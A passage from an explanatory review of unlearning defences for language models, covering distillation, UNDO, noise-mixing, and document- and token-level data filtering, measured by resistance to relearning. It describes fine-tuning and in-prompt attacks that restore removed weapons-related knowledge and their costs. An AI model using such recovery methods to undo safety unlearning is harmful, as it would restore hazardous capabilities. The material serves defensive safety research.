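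The AGNews test also seems to have been smaller than described. The paper mentions 7,600 test articles and an average of three runs, but nearly all the scores for GradDiff, RMU and KLUE are multiples of 1/256, as if each came from one test on 256 articles. On a test of that size, a single score has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, and UMU's lead of 3.9 points over GradDiff on FaithUn is a difference of ten articles. The argument about references doesn't depend on these figures, but another group needs to repeat the experiments before a developer relies on the size of the benefit.

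Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits. UMU rehearses only low-rank updates, the kind that LoRA makes. They tested fine-tuning of all the weights only on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, where UMU still reduced recovery for all four base methods. Neither model they tested has more than 4 billion parameters. Each unlearned model needs its own rehearsal, so a developer has to run UMU again for each new deletion request.

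The UMU experiments included a comparison with SAM but not with TAR or ILU, so nobody knows whether UMU, TAR or ILU best balances resistance and plasticity. The new tasks in these experiments, like those in the BECON tests, were very different from the forgotten material.

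## Rebuilding the model: distillation and filtered training data

All the defences described so far modify the trained weights. A developer can instead train a new network that never held the unwanted knowledge, either by training it to imitate an unlearned model or by leaving the material out of its training data.

### A perfect imitation that still relearns quickly

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model can behave exactly as if it had never learned something and still retain that knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. Their retrained reference was a model of the same design trained only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs on both languages. Such a match is about the best result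 that any unlearning method based on outputs could achieve.

This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's next-token probabilities instead of learning directly from the text. The difference between student and teacher fell almost to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the student on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the reference did. They also distilled the reference into a randomly initialized network, and that student relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

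A second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic, gave the same pattern. The relearning tests were fairly demanding. They ran for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean case, at ten learning rates, and Lee and colleagues reported the result from the rate most successful at relearning at each point.

The two students behaved almost identically before relearning, so the difference in speed must come from the weights they started with. In the earlier toy model, the output is zero whenever access is zero, whether storage is 1 or 0. Training that compares only outputs treats both cases the same, so it doesn't push the model to erase what is stored.

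### Why suppressed knowledge does not reach a new student

In practice, a developer has no perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text), then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized network of the same size.

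The student is trained on the same mixture of text as the original model, including the Korean. It doesn't learn Korean from this text, because the training signal comes from the teacher. As with the reference in UMU, the gradient for each token depends only on the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's.

In ordinary training, the true next token has a target of 1 and all the others have a target of 0, so every step teaches the student which token comes next. A perfect MaxEnt teacher gives each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The true token's target is then no higher than any other's, and the student has nothing to learn Korean from. The teacher may still have Korean stored in its earlier layers, but distillation passes on only the outputs.

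An imperfect teacher could leak information about the unlearned knowledge to its student. Guessing evenly among 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5, and the MaxEnt teacher's loss on Korean was 12.4. The GradDiff teacher's loss was 35.1, so it gave the right tokens far less than an even share of the probability. A student that copied this exactly would learn which tokens to avoid, and so learn something about the right answers. The leak is probably small, because the gradient is nearly the same for one tiny probability as for another.

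All the distilled students relearned the forgotten material more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the model trained without it. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The original model correctly answered about 87% of addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of multiplication and division problems. Those scores fell to 62% and 6.8% in the RMU teacher, and to 80% and 1.3% in the MaxEnt teacher. Because a student copies its teacher's behaviour, a poor teacher limits both what the student keeps and how well it forgets.

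These were all tests of direct relearning. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune the students on an unrelated task or measure how well the students learned one.

### Damaging the weights before distilling

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues' cheaper variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

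θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_u + α · β · N

Here θ_u is the unlearned model's weights, N is a fresh set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0 the student is identical to the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1 it is a randomly initialized network. The developer then repairs the student by distilling from the undamaged unlearned model, until the student regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has trained on the whole corpus once.

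Noise plays a smaller role than the name suggests. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the value used in most experiments, a weight of 0.5 and a random draw of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212, so nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. Lee and colleagues also found that α mattered much more than β. The procedure resembles Weight Distortion, an image-classifier defence that adds noise and then retrains, but it repairs the model by distilling from an unlearned teacher.

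Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning but also meant more repair training. In the language experiment, the relationship was roughly linear. At an α of 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

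The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher on the same text, which typically adds about a third to the compute. If the batches were the same size, the real figure would be between 80% and 107%, so at full strength the main saving is in labelling.

UNDO also resisted 500 steps of relearning better than SAM and two other defences in these small models. Its results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but they could repair it on only 300 million, 0.015% of that amount. They therefore had to keep the damage light, as the accuracy after repair shows.

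| α (β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last row shows the score expected from guessing. At an α of 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning of both the biology and the cybersecurity material, but it lowered MMLU by about 5 points. Other defences offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short repair, which is plausible. Repairing a model at an α of 0.6 with 35% of Gemma's training data would take 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as they used. Nobody has shown that this longer repair would reproduce the advantage seen in small models.

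### Mixing in random weights at every step

UNDO damages the model once and then repairs it. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, published in April 2026, does both at every training step:

θ_new = k · θ_old + (1 − k) · N − η · (g_retain − c · g_forget)

N is again a vector of fresh random weights, k is the share of the old weights to keep, and η is the step size. The two gradients come from the ordinary loss on the retain and forget sets, and c sets the strength of gradient ascent on the forget set. The researchers tested the method on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both common image classifiers, using three datasets of small images.

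Because k is so close to 1, a single step changes almost nothing, but the changes add up over many steps. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures, k was 0.99999. Unlearning half of the pictures took about 39,000 steps, and 0.99999 to that power is 0.68, so the original weights would still make up about two thirds of the mixture. On the smaller CIFAR sets, k was 0.9999, and the original weights would make up about a seventh.

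In the TinyImageNet test, ResNet-50 with noise alone (c = 0) came close to the retrained reference. Its accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 48.3%, against 42.9% for the reference and 59.5% for a network fine-tuned on the retain set without noise. On new pictures it scored 49.4% and the reference 49.5%. Unlearning took 100 passes through the data, compared with 400 for training from scratch. Adding gradient ascent brought no further benefit.

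The researchers measure resistance by retraining each network on the forgotten pictures for 100 passes and adding up the error rates measured after each pass. A network that got 80% of the pictures wrong for ten passes and none wrong afterwards would score 8. In one comparison, the retrained reference scored 44.9, SCRUB 8.4 and plain fine-tuning 4.3. Networks unlearned with noise consistently scored high while staying close to the reference in accuracy.

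That advantage may depend on the attacker's optimiser. The classifiers relearned with stochastic gradient descent. The researchers also removed nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then had the model relearn it with Adam, the type of optimiser developers normally use for language models. Adding noise to ESD, an existing method for removing concepts, cut the share of nude images from 41% to 22%. But the delay score, which here adds up a loss instead of an error rate, fell from 538 to 524, so the model relearned slightly faster than without the noise.

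The theory doesn't rule this out. For a bowl-shaped loss, it shows that the delay under gradient descent is *at most* the condition number times the initial excess loss. Mixing in random weights tends to raise this upper bound, but unlike BECON's bound, an upper bound can't guarantee slow relearning.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

If a model never learns something, there is nothing to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning WMDP's biology material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and some on filtered data.

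Their filter has two stages. First, a language model extracts key terms from the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a simple search checks every training document for them. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics cards, and the classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the search flags, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

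The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues had to correct for this flaw before they could measure what the models didn't know. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version where the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models performed at chance on it.

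Fine-tuning the filtered models on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText did not change their biology scores, while models protected with Circuit Breakers quickly lost their protection in the same test. This is close to the control that the six-task experiment on Zephyr lacked. If unrelated training raised scores only by making models better at guessing, the filtered models should have improved too. The models and fine-tuning data differ from those in the Zephyr experiment, but the result makes it more likely that the recovery there came from knowledge still in the weights.

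O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the dangerous material itself, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this over ten times longer than the models with protections added after training. The filtered models still learn the material, as any working model would, but they have to learn it for the first time.

In absolute terms, the attack took little compute. It ran for 17 hours on two graphics cards, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data will be harder to get than compute, since building WMDP cost over $200,000. That difficulty helps only where the dangerous material is scarce, and this attack used an existing collection of papers.

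### When the prompt supplies the information

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, because that method disrupts how the model processes the subject as well as what it remembers. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

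How much this matters depends on why the developer wanted to remove the knowledge. If the goal was to protect privacy or copyright, it is hardly a failure, since the user must already have the document. It is more serious for weapons knowledge, because a capable model with a search tool can find papers and explain them.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team suggests this is because a fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model can produce abuse without precise knowledge.

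### Finer filters and suppression during training

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short unwanted passages in documents that look harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, treating medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a related subject to preserve. They either excluded medical tokens from the loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

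For the same loss of medical knowledge, this method did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents did. The benefit grew with scale. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. It scored around chance on two medical exams. It still learned to follow general instructions about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, and it learned to refuse medical questions better. This is some evidence of plasticity, which researchers have tested for few other defences in this area.

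However, a large gap in knowledge doesn't necessarily take long to close. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested a more active defence, in which the model trains on filtered data but takes one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The losses are changes from the unfiltered model, so higher numbers mean more damage.

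| Method | General text loss | Loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER multiplied the fine-tuning needed to recover the medical knowledge by 20, with little additional damage to biology knowledge. The multiple was only 3 in the smallest model, so this defence also improved with scale. Gradient ascent usually wrecks a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps keeps repairing the damage. That training contains little medicine, so it is less likely to restore the medical knowledge.

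The last column isn't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two tests measure different things. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, roughly one book, which can't contain all the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model. Most of what the model learns so quickly must be the vocabulary and style of medical papers. After much longer fine-tuning, the token-filtered model had caught up on medical questions with the model that had document filtering alone, but the DETER model was still behind. Prediction loss therefore probably exaggerates how fast usable facts return, and the exam-style questions are the better guide for a developer who worries about facts.

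The labels are another weak point. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from the same forget set that defines the benchmark, an advantage that a developer facing a vaguer hazard won't have. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge. It proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into chosen weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. In its tests, this method tolerated labelling errors. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can also work if it errs on the side of removing too much, though more harmless text is then lost.

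### Who can afford to rebuild

For a developer who is about to train a model, filtering the data adds only around 1% to the compute. The resulting model withstands unrelated fine-tuning, and the developer doesn't have to tune a penalty or simulate attacks during training. Distillation can also add little work, because companies often distil a large model into a smaller one anyway to reduce running costs. Applying unlearning to the large model first adds only a short step.

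The developer has to know in advance what to leave out of the training data, and the filters now in use are less specific than those in the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes its own model, lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but defers filters for individual harms to future training runs.

Filtering adds 1% to the compute of a planned training run, but using it to delete something from a finished model means repeating the whole run, and doing so again for the next request. UNDO takes less compute than full retraining, but the resulting model is less resistant to relearning. A developer could collect requests and act on all of them at the next planned training run, but the old model would keep the data until then.

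Distillation is also an awkward fit for privacy requests. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both the teacher and the student learned from text that included the forgotten material. That knowledge may be very hard to restore in the student, but exact unlearning requires a model whose training never involved the data. If the developer knows which documents to delete and can afford to train a new model, leaving those documents out gives a stronger guarantee. Distillation makes more sense for a broad subject such as virology, where nobody can list every document the model learned it from.
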